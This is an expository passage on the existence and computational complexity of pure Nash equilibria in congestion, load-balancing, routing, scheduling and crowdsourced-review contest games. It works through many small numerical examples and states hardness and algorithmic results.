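For identical players and an action graph of bounded treewidth, the algorithm of Jiang and Leyton-Brown needs no limit on the number of strategies. Suppose 20 identical traders choose among 50 places along a street, and the payoff at each place depends only on the loads there and at the two adjacent places. There are more than 10^17 load vectors, but an algorithm can go along the street and record only the loads of the last few places, the number of traders placed so far, the lowest payoff any of them receives, and the highest payoff a newcomer could get. In an equilibrium, no trader can get a higher payoff by moving. Moves between adjacent places need a separate check, because leaving one place changes the payoff at the next. The number of possible records is polynomial in n and in the number of different payoffs, and a longer street adds more steps.

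This method relies on the traders being identical. In group activity selection, the payoff from an activity depends only on its own load, so the action graph has no links between strategies. Yet deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete when the players' preferences differ and the number of activities is unlimited.

In graphical games, a simple network of players can also keep p out of the exponent. Lampis and Lu consider networks whose players can be arranged in a line so that at most c links cross any gap between neighbours in the line. Their algorithm decides whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists in time p^c multiplied by a fixed power of the size of the game.

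### Approximate pure equilibria

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's bound for approximate pure equilibria is proportional to p²λ, where λ is the most a payoff can change per unit of total change in the loads. To prove it, they first extend the players' best replies to fractional loads.

Suppose 999 players choose between two roads, and all of them prefer the emptier one. If the loads are 499 and 500, everyone's best reply is the first road, which would change the loads to 999 and 0. If the loads are 500 and 499, everyone's best reply is the second road, which would change them to 0 and 999. The average of these two replies is 499.5 and 499.5, which is also the midpoint of the two original load vectors. If best replies between whole-number loads are defined by averaging in this way, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every anonymous game has a load vector that equals its own reply.

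The loads at the balanced point are an average of the replies to at most p nearby load vectors. The proof first gives every player a best reply to one of these vectors, then moves some players to their best replies to the others, in roughly the proportions of the average. Since the vectors are close together, a best reply to one is nearly a best reply to the others. Hall's theorem guarantees enough suitable players to move. Rounding the numbers moved changes the loads by about 2p², which accounts for the p² in the bound. The proof leaves out one player until the end and then gives her a best reply to the rest.

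With the constants in the proof, nobody can gain more than 4(p + 1)(2p + 1)λ, which is 112λ for three strategies. With 10,000 players, payoffs between 0 and 1, and λ = 1/10,000, the gain is at most 0.0112. Matching pennies shows that no general bound can be smaller than λ. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured that p²λ could be improved to a multiple of pλ. Since the payoff tables have about n^p entries, p remains in the exponent of n even for their linear-time algorithm.

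The bound is not useful when one extra person can change a payoff sharply, as in Igarashi and colleagues' reduction, where one more participant can make an acceptable group unacceptable. If mixed profiles are allowed, payoffs no longer need to change slowly. Liu credits Yu Cheng, Ilias Diakonikolas and Alistair Stewart with an algorithm for payoffs between 0 and 1. For any fixed α > 0, it finds a mixed profile in which nobody can gain more than n^(−1 + α) by switching strategies, and it takes polynomial time for each fixed number of strategies.

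## Players of different weight: load balancing and routing

When players have different weights, Rosenthal's potential depends on the order in which the users of a resource arrive. On a road whose cost is the square of the load, a car of weight 1 followed by a lorry of weight 2 adds 1 + 9 = 10 to the potential, while the lorry followed by the car adds 4 + 9 = 13. Rosenthal's proof therefore does not cover weighted games. Some of them have a pure equilibrium for other reasons, and others have none.

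### Jobs that choose machines

In a load-balancing game, each of n jobs chooses one of m machines. The load of a machine is the total weight of its jobs, and all jobs on it have the same cost, which rises with the load. The cost is often the load divided by the machine's speed. *The structure and complexity of Nash equilibria for a selfish routing game* (Fotakis, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2009) studies this game as traffic on parallel links and credits Kurt Mehlhorn with a short proof that it always has a pure equilibrium.

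The proof lists the machines' costs from highest to lowest. Suppose three equally fast machines have loads 9, 4 and 2, and a job of weight 3 moves from the first to the third. The loads become 6, 4 and 5, so the sorted list changes from 9, 4, 2 to 6, 5, 4. Every improving move lowers the cost of the machine the job leaves, and the machine it joins ends up with a lower cost than the old machine had before the move. The new list therefore comes before the old one in dictionary order. No list can occur twice, so the moves must end, and they can end only at an equilibrium.

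If costs can stay level as the load rises, the same argument works with a sorted list of the jobs' costs. It also works if some jobs can use only some of the machines, but it does need all jobs on a machine to have the same cost. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (Takazawa, 2024) allows the cost to depend on exactly which players use the resource, rather than on their total weight, provided an extra player never lowers it. A pure equilibrium then exists even if each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, which extends a theorem of Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking for weighted games.

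A sequence of improving moves can be very long. For n jobs on m identical machines, Gairing and colleagues report sequences of at least (n/(m − 1))^(m − 1) / (2(m − 1)!) best replies, which is more than 10 trillion for 1,000 jobs and 11 machines. But if the heaviest job that can gain moves at each step, at most n moves are needed.

### Largest job first

A faster way to find an equilibrium is to place the jobs one at a time, from heaviest to lightest, each on the machine where its cost is lowest. Take two identical machines and jobs of weight 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3:

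| Next job | Load if it joins A | Load if it joins B | Choice | New loads (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | A | (5, 0) |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | B | (5, 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | B | (5, 7) |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | A | (8, 7) |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | B | (8, 10) |

No job can now gain by moving. Even a job of weight 3 on machine B would raise its cost from 10 to 11.

A new job gives jobs on other machines no reason to move. A job already on the same machine is at least as heavy as the new job and has the same cost, so if the new job cannot do better elsewhere, neither can the older one. The order matters, because placing the same jobs from lightest to heaviest can put 3, 3 and 5 on one machine and 3 and 4 on the other. A job of weight 3 on the first machine could then lower its cost from 11 to 10 by moving.

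Fotakis and colleagues show that the method takes about n(m + log n) steps. It works for machines of different speeds and any common costs that never fall as the load rises. But it can fail if some jobs are restricted to certain machines. Suppose a job of weight 5 can use A or B and goes to A, then a job arrives with weight 3 that can use only A. The first job's cost rises to 8, and it would be lower on B. Gairing and colleagues describe a polynomial-time algorithm, based on network flows, for identical machines with such restrictions.

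A better equilibrium than the one in the table puts the jobs of weight 5 and 4 on one machine and the three jobs of weight 3 on the other, giving each machine a load of 9. Fotakis and colleagues prove that finding the pure equilibrium with the lowest maximum cost is NP-hard, even on identical machines, and so is finding the one with the highest. For the lowest, they reduce from 3-Partition, the problem of dividing 3m numbers into m groups of three with equal sums. Each number becomes the weight of a job, so a solution gives all m machines the same load, and no job can gain by moving.

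3-Partition is *strongly* NP-complete, meaning that it stays NP-complete even if all the numbers are small. A polynomial-time algorithm can still get close to the best equilibrium. For any fixed ε > 0, it finds an assignment whose highest cost is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible, then turns this into an equilibrium without raising the highest cost.

### When costs differ from player to player

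Milchtaich's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium in single-choice games with player-specific costs that never fall, but only when all players have the same weight. Milchtaich also gives a weighted game with three players and three resources that has no pure equilibrium. The costs below have the same structure as that game's, and Ann, Bea and Cleo have weights 1, 2 and 3.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
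|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 3, 4 at loads 1, 3 | 1, 2, 5, 6 at loads 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| Bea | 100 | 2, 5 at loads 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4, 5 at loads 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Cleo | 3 | 100 | 1, 2, 4, 5 at loads 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Ann prefers C if Cleo is not there, and B if she is. Bea prefers whichever of B and C Ann is not using. Cleo prefers C if Bea is not there, and A if she is. If Ann is on C, Bea must be on B and Cleo on C, but then Ann would move to B. If Ann is on B, Bea must be on C and Cleo on A, but then Ann would move to C.

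The proof for equal weights breaks down because a departure no longer cancels an arrival when the two players have different weights. Suppose Ann is on B and Cleo, who has weight 3, is alone on C. Bea, who has weight 2, joins C and raises its load to 5. Cleo then leaves, which lowers the load to 2. C is now less crowded than before Bea arrived, so Ann wants to move there.

With two resources, a pure Nash equilibrium always exists, even when players have different weights. The earlier proof that improving moves cannot form a cycle still works, because the total weight is constant, so one resource is at its lowest load whenever the other is at its highest. Milchtaich also shows that with two players, any sequence of best replies ends. Three players and three resources are therefore the smallest numbers for which a game can have no equilibrium.

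### Machines with their own priority lists

Jobs on the same machine also have different costs if the machine processes them one after another and each job's cost is its finishing time. *Scheduling Games with Machine-Dependent Priority Lists* (2019) studies games in which each machine has its own priority order for the jobs. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A pure equilibrium always exists if all machines have the same speed, even if their priority lists differ.

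An equilibrium also always exists on two machines if one is faster than the other by the same factor for every job. An algorithm finds one by starting with all the jobs on the faster machine. It then goes through them in the slower machine's order of priority and moves each job that would finish earlier there. Each job that moves queues behind those that moved before it, so it does not delay them.

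It remains to check that no job k that has moved to the slower machine would want to go back. It would only want to if jobs ahead of it on the faster machine have since left. Let l be the last of these to leave. On the slower machine, l finishes after k by at least l's processing time there. Since l gained by moving, it would have finished even later on the faster machine. Its processing time is no longer on the faster machine than on the slower one, so the jobs ahead of l on the faster machine take longer in total than k now needs to finish. Job k would have to wait for those same jobs if it went back, so it stays where it is.

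The guarantee does not extend to two machines when the ratio of processing times differs from job to job. Suppose job a takes 1 hour on machine 1 and 7 on machine 2, job b takes 7 and 4, and job c takes 5 and 4. Machine 1 processes c first, then b, then a, while machine 2 processes a first, then c, then b. None of the eight profiles is an equilibrium:

| Machines of a, b, c | Finishing times | Profitable switch |
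|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 7, 12, 5 | b to machine 2, for 11 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 7, 11, 5 | a to machine 1, for 6 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 6, 4, 5 | c to machine 2, for 4 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1, 8, 4 | b to machine 1, for 7 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 8, 7, 4 | a to machine 2, for 7 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 7, 7, 11 | c to machine 1, for 5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 13, 12, 5 | a to machine 2, for 7 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 7, 15, 11 | c to machine 1, for 5 |

### A car and a lorry

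In a road network, an equilibrium can be missing even with common costs and only two players. Milchtaich gives an example with a car of weight 1 and a lorry of weight 2, both travelling from S to T. If x is the load, the roads cost:

| SX | SY | XY | XT | YT | ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x²/8 | 27 | 15x | 32 | 5x | 31x |

The lorry always does best on SXT or SYT. SYT never costs it more than 42, while the direct road costs it at least 62 and SXYT at least 44.5. If the lorry is on SXT, the car's best route is SXYT. If the lorry is on SYT, the car's best route is the direct road. That leaves four profiles to consider:

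| Car | Lorry | Their costs | Profitable switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST | SXT | 31, 36.5 | Car to SXYT, for 30.125 |
| SXYT | SXT | 30.125, 42.125 | Lorry to SYT, for 42 |
| SXYT | SYT | 31.125, 42 | Car to ST, for 31 |
| ST | SYT | 31, 37 | Lorry to SXT, for 36.5 |

Removing the direct road leaves the Wheatstone network, where a weighted game always has a pure equilibrium if every player may use every road.

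SX is the only road whose cost does not follow a straight line. If all costs have the form ax + b, every weighted game has a pure equilibrium. The proof adds the players to each road one at a time and sums each player's weight times the road's cost when she arrives. This sum is the same whatever the order of arrival. On a road with cost x, for example, the car followed by the lorry gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, and the lorry followed by the car gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. The total over all roads is a potential, because when a player moves, it changes by her weight times the change in her cost.

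Finding an equilibrium is still hard with linear costs. Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues prove in *Node-Max-Cut and the Complexity of Equilibrium in Linear Weighted Congestion Games* that finding one is PLS-complete even if all players have the same origin and destination and the network consists only of parts joined in series or in parallel. If the players have equal weights and share an origin and destination, a minimum-cost flow finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

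### Deciding existence in weighted networks

Dunkel and Schulz (2006), in *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games*, prove that deciding whether a weighted network game has a pure equilibrium is strongly NP-complete, even if all players share an origin and a destination. They build a known network without an equilibrium into a larger game that encodes 3-Partition. The input lists each road's cost for every load up to the total weight, so the difficulty does not come from very large weights. The 2008 journal version adds that the problem is strongly NP-hard even for a fixed number of players.

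Milchtaich later proved NP-completeness for just two players, using the car and the lorry. If the cost of SX is 10x²/9 instead of 9x²/8, the second row of the table becomes an equilibrium. The lorry's cost is then 42 on both SXT and SYT, so any extra cost on the way to X makes it leave SXT. Milchtaich adds a second network between S and the start of the road to X. The car and the lorry can both cross this network at no cost only if their routes through it share no road. Deciding whether such routes exist is the disjoint paths problem, which is NP-complete.

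Player-specific costs make the problem hard even on a simple network. Dunkel and Schulz show that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is strongly NP-complete on parallel roads when players have different weights and each player's cost for a road has the form ax + b. Their proof requires that the number of roads can grow. A game on parallel roads always has an equilibrium if players differ only in their weights or only in their costs.

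Dunkel and Schulz also consider players who can split their weight into whole units and send them by different routes. Suppose Ann sends one unit from S to T₁, and Bea sends two units from S to T₂. Each can send a unit directly or through the other's destination. When a road carries one, two or three units, the cost per unit is 5, 7 or 9 from S to T₁; 0, 6 or 7 from S to T₂; and 4, 8 or 12 from T₁ to T₂. The road from T₂ to T₁ is free.

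| Ann's unit | Bea's two units | Their costs | Profitable switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Both direct | 5, 12 | Bea sends one through T₁, for 11 |
| Direct | One each way | 7, 11 | Ann goes through T₂, for 6 |
| Through T₂ | One each way | 6, 15 | Bea sends both direct, for 14 |
| Through T₂ | Both direct | 7, 14 | Ann goes direct, for 5 |

Bea's delay is at least 30 if she sends both units through T₁, so she never does that, and the game has no equilibrium. Bea behaves differently from two separate players with one unit each because she considers the delay each of her units causes the other.

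Deciding whether these games have a pure Nash equilibrium is strongly NP-hard even if one player has weight 2 and all others have weight 1. The proof adds a third player, Cleo, to the game of Ann and Bea. If Cleo takes the road from S to T₂, her cost is 8, and her extra load lets Ann and Bea reach an equilibrium. Her other route costs 7, plus 1/m for each of the m "clause players" who use it. She therefore stays on the road from S to T₂ only if all m clause players are on the other route, which then also costs her 8.

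Each clause player represents one clause of a logical formula and has a delay of ½ on the route she shares with Cleo. Her alternative route uses roads that are also used by the players who set her clause's variables, and it has no delay unless at least one of those players makes the clause true. In equilibrium she stays on the shared route only if her clause is true, so the game has an equilibrium exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

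### Strategies that affect one another

The other half of Dunkel and Schulz's work concerns games in which all players have the same weight, but the load on one strategy affects the cost of another. An ice-cream seller, for example, may lose customers to sellers on the next beach as well as on her own. Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz introduced these games in *Local-Effect Games* and found that they often, but not always, have pure equilibria.

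All players choose from the same list of strategies. The cost of a strategy is a function of its own load, plus a "local effect" from each related strategy. This effect is zero if nobody uses the related strategy and rises with that strategy's load. The game is *bidirectional* if the effect of a on b is the same function as the effect of b on a.

A bidirectional game with linear local effects has a potential. Suppose each user of a adds c to the cost of b, and vice versa. The potential then contains the term c · xₐ · x_b, where xₐ and x_b are the loads. A player who joins b raises this term by c · xₐ, which is the cost that the users of a impose on her. This equality fails when the effects are nonlinear, and Dunkel and Schulz prove that deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is then NP-complete.

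With linear local effects, an equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PLS-complete. The proof uses a game in which each of n players chooses one of n logical variables and sets it to "true" or "false". Large costs ensure that exactly one player sets each variable, and the local effects penalise giving the same value to variables in the same clause. In some games with linear local effects, the players need exponentially many improving moves to reach an equilibrium. Deciding whether they can reach one from a given profile in at most k moves is NP-complete if k is written in unary.

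The number of strategies in this proof grows with the number of players. When the number of strategies is fixed, the load-vector search for anonymous games finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, whether or not the effects are linear.

### Why few resources help less

When players have equal weights and the number of resources is fixed, an algorithm can search all the load vectors. This approach has two problems when weights differ. First, there can be exponentially many load vectors. Twenty jobs of equal weight can put only 21 different loads on the first of two machines, but 20 jobs of weight 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can put 2^20 = 1,048,576 different loads on it. Second, the flow test no longer works, because it only counts how many players to assign to each strategy, and the algorithm must now find players whose weights add up to the required loads.

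The problem can be NP-complete even when the number of machines is fixed. The proof is a reduction from Partition, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the numbers add up to 2T. Ann, Bea and Cleo play their game on machines A, B and C, and three more players play a copy of it on three other machines. There are also two machines P and Q, and for each number, a job whose weight is ten times that number. These jobs have delay 0 on P or Q and 100 on any other machine.

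Cleo can now leave her game by moving to P, where her cost is 0 if the jobs there weigh at most 10T in total and 100 if they weigh more. Her counterpart in the other game has the same option on Q. All other costs for using somebody else's machine are 100.

If the numbers split evenly, the jobs can divide equally between P and Q. Cleo and her counterpart then leave their games, and the remaining players reach an equilibrium, with Ann on C and Bea on B. Otherwise, either P or Q is always too full, so one of the two games keeps all three of its players and has no equilibrium. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is therefore NP-complete even with only eight machines and costs that never fall as the load rises.

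This proof needs numbers with many digits, because Partition is easy when the numbers are small. Deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is also easy when the weights are small and there are few resources. Irfan, Chan and Soundy's *Equilibria Computation in Multidimensional Congestion Games* gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the number of resources is fixed and the total weight is not too large. For each load vector, the algorithm finds the strategies each player would be content with, then adds the players one at a time and records which loads they can produce.

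Suppose the algorithm is testing loads of 5 on machine A and 4 on machine B, for jobs of weight 2, 3 and 4. At these loads the first job accepts only A, and the others accept either machine. The possible loads on A are:

| Jobs placed so far | Possible loads on A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 2, 5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2, 5, 6, 9 |

The target of 5 is in the last row, so there is an equilibrium with the jobs of weight 2 and 3 on A and the job of weight 4 on B. This technique, called dynamic programming, saves work by storing only the possible loads, not the many choices that lead to them.

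With m machines and total weight W, there are at most (W + 1)^m load vectors to test, and each test uses a table of at most that size for each player. For 20 jobs of total weight 100 on three machines, there are at most 5,151 load vectors, compared with about 3.5 billion profiles. But if the weights have 30 digits, the table is far too large to write down.

The method also works when strategies are sets of resources and costs are player-specific, because it considers one player at a time. With equal weights, W is n, and the time grows roughly like n^(2m + 1) for a fixed number of roads m. For five roads this is n^11, whereas the earlier search over the numbers of players on each path tests up to about n^32 cases.

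### Demands in several dimensions

A player may affect a resource in more than one way. A data transfer, for example, can place separate demands on a network's speed and its error tolerance. In a k-dimensional congestion game, each player has a list of k demands instead of a single weight, and the cost of a resource depends on the total of each demand over its users.

Irfan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete in these games even if every demand is 0 or 1 and the number of dimensions grows only like log n. They write the weights of an ordinary weighted game in binary, with one dimension for each digit. A player of weight 6, for instance, gets the demands 1, 1, 0. If the totals on a road are 2, 1 and 3, the total weight there is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 3 = 13, so the road's cost can still be computed from its total weight. The number of dimensions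 stays small because weighted games are hard even when the weights are small.

The problem is also NP-complete if each player has a demand of 1 in one dimension and 0 in the rest, and the number of dimensions is proportional to n. If all players had the same demands, the game would be equivalent to one with equal weights and would always have an equilibrium.

The dynamic programming algorithm still works, but it must track k totals for each resource. If W is the largest total in any dimension, there are up to (W + 1)^(km) combinations of loads. For three resources, two dimensions and a total of 20 in each dimension, that is 21^6, or about 86 million. The running time is polynomial in n, p and W only if both m and k are fixed.

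Placing the largest job first also works for single-choice games with costs that never fall, if the players can be ordered so that each has at least as large a demand as the next in every dimension. For example, a lorry that is both longer and heavier than a car would go first. If one vehicle is longer and the other is heavier, neither is larger, and the method does not apply.

### Approximate equilibria

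A weighted game without an equilibrium may still have an α-approximate one, in which no player can cut her cost by more than a factor of α. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020) studies games whose costs are polynomials of degree at most d with non-negative coefficients. Earlier work had shown that these games always have a d-approximate equilibrium. When d = 1, this equilibrium is exact, which agrees with the result for linear costs.

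Christodoulou and colleagues prove that for large d, some games have no α-approximate equilibrium for any α below √d/(2 ln d). The true threshold for large d therefore lies between roughly √d/ln d and d. The best earlier lower bound was about 1.153. For small degrees, the new bounds are about 1.054 for d = 2, 1.107 for d = 3 and 1.153 for d = 4.

Their games have one heavy player and several light ones, but a version with a single light player shows how they work. The heavy player has weight 2 and chooses either the resources a₀ and a₁ or the resources b₀ and b₁. The light player has weight 1 and chooses either a₀ and b₁ or b₀ and a₁. The cost is 13x for a₀ and b₀, and 3x² for a₁ and b₁.

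If the players meet on a₁ or b₁, the heavy player's cost is 26 + 27 = 53. By switching, she would meet the light player on a₀ or b₀ instead and lower her cost to 39 + 12 = 51. If they meet on a₀ or b₀, the light player's cost is 39 + 3 = 42, and switching would lower it to 13 + 27 = 40. Every profile is one of these two kinds, so some player can always reduce her cost by a factor of at least 53/51, or about 1.039. The game therefore has no 1.03-approximate equilibrium.

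A game can lack an α-approximate equilibrium for large α only if it has many players. Christodoulou and colleagues show that if costs never fall as the load rises, every game with n players has an n-approximate equilibrium, so every two-player game has a 2-approximate one. This bound is nearly the best possible, because some games with n players have no α-approximate equilibrium for α up to the order of n/ln n.

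The decision problem remains hard for approximate equilibria. With polynomial costs of a fixed degree, some games have no α-approximate equilibrium when α is below a certain bound, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for every rational α from 1 up to that bound. The proof takes a game that has no such equilibrium on its own and connects it to a set of players who simulate a logical circuit. Each of these players always has one strategy that is better than the others by a factor of more than α, so they compute the circuit's output correctly in any α-approximate equilibrium. The players in the connected game can then reach an α-approximate equilibrium exactly when the output is true. A similar proof covers arbitrary nondecreasing costs, for α up to the order of n/ln n.

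## Quality levels as strategies: the contest game for crowdsourced reviews

Many blockchains have a treasury that periodically funds new projects, and the proposals need reviews. *Parallel Contests for Crowdsourcing Reviews* (Birmpas, Kovalchuk and colleagues, 2022) models the reviewers as players who decide how good a review to write and are rewarded according to everyone's choices. Mavronicolas and Spirakis generalised this model in their 2023 contest game.

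### Payments and costs

Each of n reviewers chooses a quality from 1 to Q. A review of quality q takes effort f_q, which rises with q. Reviewer i's payoff is

uᵢ = Pᵢ − Λ(sᵢ, f_q),

where Pᵢ is her payment, sᵢ is her skill and Λ gives the cost of her effort. The usual choice for Λ is skill times effort. Despite its name, a higher skill therefore makes effort more expensive. If f₁ = 0, quality 1 means writing nothing and participation is voluntary. If f₁ is positive, everybody has to write something.

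A payment rule is *player-invariant* if it pays every reviewer the same amount for the same quality, and *player-specific* if the amount may also depend on the reviewer. It is *oblivious* if the payment for a quality does not depend on the loads of the other qualities. Under *proportional* payments, each reviewer's share of a fixed budget equals her share of the total effort. This rule is player-invariant, but it is not oblivious because when one reviewer puts in more effort, the others' shares fall.

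The contest game is a single-choice game with the qualities as resources if payments are oblivious, but otherwise it is not a congestion game in the usual sense.

### A potential for the simplest payments

A pure equilibrium always exists if payments are both player-invariant and oblivious. Let P_q(x) be the payment for quality q when x reviewers choose it. Mavronicolas and Spirakis use the potential

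Φ = Σ [P_q(1) + P_q(2) + … + P_q(x_q)] − Σ Λ(sᵢ, f_qᵢ),

where the first sum is over the qualities and the second over the reviewers, with qᵢ the quality that reviewer i chooses. The first part is Rosenthal's potential with payments in place of costs. The second part changes only through the cost of the reviewer who moves, so Φ rises by exactly her gain.

Suppose three reviewers with skills 1, 2 and 3 choose between two qualities, which take efforts 1 and 3. Those who choose quality 1 share 6 equally, and those who choose quality 2 share 12 equally. If all three choose quality 1, the potential is 6 + 3 + 2 − (1 + 2 + 3) = 5. If the reviewer with skill 1 then moves to quality 2, her payoff rises by 8, from 2 − 1 = 1 to 12 − 3 = 9. The potential also rises by 8, to (6 + 3) + 12 − (3 + 2 + 3) = 13. After that, no reviewer can gain by switching.

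Mavronicolas and Spirakis leave open how hard it is to find an equilibrium in these games, though earlier results settle two cases. If payments never rise with the load, as in the example, Milchtaich's method of adding players one at a time finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. If Q is fixed, the load-vector search does so for any payments. The case with many qualities and payments that can rise with the load remains open. Mavronicolas and Spirakis doubt that this case is PLS-hard, because the known PLS-hardness proofs for congestion games all rely on strategies with several resources.

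### Two reviewers, three qualities and one prize

An equilibrium can be missing if payments are player-invariant but not oblivious. In their example, two equally skilled reviewers compete for a prize, which goes to the better review or is split equally in a tie. With all amounts multiplied by six, the prize is 6 and reviews of quality 1, 2 and 3 cost 2, 4 and 6. The payoffs to Ann and Bea are:

| Ann's quality | Bea chooses 1 | Bea chooses 2 | Bea chooses 3 |
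|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| 2 | 2, −2 | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| 3 | 0, −2 | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

The best reply to quality 1 is 2, which wins the prize at the lowest cost. The best reply to 2 is 3. The best reply to 3 is 1, because winning is impossible and a tie costs too much. No two choices are best replies to each other, so there is no pure equilibrium.

Three is the smallest number of quality levels for which such an example exists, because equally skilled reviewers with player-invariant payments play a symmetric game, and every symmetric game with two strategies has a pure equilibrium.

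Even with only two qualities and oblivious payments, a game with player-specific payments may have no pure equilibrium. Mavronicolas and Spirakis give an example with two reviewers, in which one is paid well when they choose different qualities and the other when they choose the same one. This is the same game as the one with Ann, Bea and the two rooms.

### Proportional payments

The abstract of *Parallel Contests for Crowdsourcing Reviews* states that its reward scheme always has pure equilibria, for any set of proposals and reviewers. Bilò, Mavronicolas and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Discrete Tullock Contests*, give a counterexample with proportional payments and three qualities. The budget is 36, the efforts are 0, 1 and 2, and Ann and Bea have skills 5 and 14. Their payoffs are:

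| Ann's effort | Bea's effort is 0 | Bea's effort is 1 | Bea's effort is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 22 | 0, 8 |
| 1 | 31, 0 | 13, 4 | 7, −4 |
| 2 | 26, 0 | 14, −2 | 8, −10 |

If both choose effort 1, Ann gains by raising hers to 2. Bea then does better by writing nothing, after which Ann goes back to 1 and then Bea does too. In each of the other five profiles, one of them can also gain by switching. The example does not depend on how the rule treats the case where nobody writes. If Ann and Bea split the budget equally in that case, they would get 18 each, and either could still do better by choosing effort 1.

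Mavronicolas and Spirakis had already found a family of such games in which participation is mandatory. The smallest has efforts 1, 2 and 3, a budget of 1, and skills 3/19 and 3/31.

The game has no pure equilibrium because efforts come in steps. If Ann and Bea could choose any effort, they would be in equilibrium at about 1.40 and 0.50, neither of which is on the list. Klunover and Morgan (2018) observed the same effect in *Contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, where two players value a prize at 1 and 2. If they can choose any non-negative effort, the equilibrium efforts are 2/9 and 4/9. If they can choose only 1/9, 1/5 or 2/3, there is no pure equilibrium. Valuing the prize twice as much has the same effect on choices as having half the skill, so this is also a contest game with proportional payments.

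Some contests have no pure equilibrium even when efforts are continuous. In a Tullock contest, the standard model with proportional prizes, each contestant has an elasticity that determines whether her cost function is convex or concave. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists when O(log n) contestants have an elasticity greater than 1 and at most 2. Bilò and colleagues point out that its methods search continuous ranges of effort and may not work for a fixed list of qualities.

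### Equally skilled reviewers

Klunover and Morgan prove that a contest between two equally skilled reviewers with proportional payments always has a pure equilibrium, whichever finite list of positive efforts they choose from. In equilibrium, both efforts are among the two available levels closest to the continuous equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that a player gains as much by choosing x instead of y against an opponent who chooses x as against one who chooses y, because the two shares always add up to 1. With only two efforts available, one of them is therefore at least as good as the other whatever the opponent does.

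Mavronicolas and Spirakis allow any number of equally skilled reviewers. For a budget of 1, skills of 1 and mandatory participation, they prove that improving moves always end in a unique equilibrium, in which everyone chooses the lowest quality. To see why, let B be the total effort of the others. A reviewer who lowers her effort from g to f saves g − f and loses a payment of

B(g − f) / ((B + f)(B + g)).

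She gains if (B + f)(B + g) is more than B, which always holds when every effort is at least 1. Every improving move is then to a lower quality.

The result depends on this scale, where even the worst review takes effort equal to the whole budget. Suppose instead that two reviewers choose between efforts 0.2 and 0.3. If both choose 0.2, each gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and a reviewer who moves to 0.3 still gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If both choose 0.3, each gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and a reviewer who moves to 0.2 still gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. All four profiles are therefore equilibria. Bilò and colleagues show that this happens with two reviewers and two qualities when the two efforts add up to half the budget.

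Larger budgets can also support better reviews. With convenient numbers, one of the paper's constructions has three reviewers of skill 1, a budget of 9, and three quality levels that require efforts of 0, 2 and 3. If everyone chooses the middle quality, each gets 3 − 2 = 1. A reviewer who moved up alone would get 27/7 − 3, or about 0.86, and one who wrote nothing would get 0, so this is an equilibrium.

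Mavronicolas and Spirakis give a condition that guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium when reviewers have different skills. They assume that the budget is 1, every effort is at least 1, and cost equals skill times effort. Everyone choosing quality 1 is then an equilibrium if every skill is at least f₂/(f₂ − f₁). For example, if f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 2, skills of at least 2 are enough.

### Payments that depend on who chose what

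With player-specific payments, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even if all reviewers have the same skill. The proof reduces from the same problem for arbitrary games whose payoffs can be computed in polynomial time. Mavronicolas and Spirakis credit the NP-completeness of that problem to Sartaj Sahni's 1974 work.

The reduction turns the game's strategies into quality levels and sets each reviewer's payment to her payoff in the original game plus the cost of her effort. The cost cancels, so her payoff is the same in both games. Adding a constant to every payoff keeps the payments positive.

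These payments can depend on the whole profile, including which reviewer chose which quality. In the earlier reduction from 3-SAT, for instance, two players play matching pennies only if a particular checker has chosen "no". Every player in that game has two strategies, so the contest game is NP-complete with only two qualities if payments can be this specific. A polynomial algorithm for constant Q therefore has to restrict the payments, for example to those that depend only on the reviewer, her quality and the loads.

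The problem stays NP-complete under that restriction if Q can grow. A reduction from group activity selection turns each activity into a quality, adds another quality for staying at home, and sets the payments to reproduce each player's preferences. A reviewer's payment then depends only on who she is, which quality she chooses and how many others choose it. The same reduction carries over the W[1]-hardness of group activity selection, so an FPT algorithm for the parameter Q is unlikely.

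### Contiguous profiles

For constant Q, Mavronicolas and Spirakis propose an algorithm that orders the reviewers from most to least skilled and tests one profile for each load vector. This profile is *contiguous*, meaning that the first reviewers in the order choose quality 1, the next ones quality 2, and so on. With four reviewers and loads (2, 1, 1), the two most skilled choose quality 1, the third chooses 2 and the last chooses 3. Effort lowers the most skilled reviewers' utility most, so it seems natural for them to choose the quality levels that require the least effort.

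There are C(n + Q − 1, Q − 1) load vectors, and each has exactly one contiguous profile. Testing a profile takes at most about nQ² steps, which gives a total of

n · Q² · C(n + Q − 1, Q − 1).

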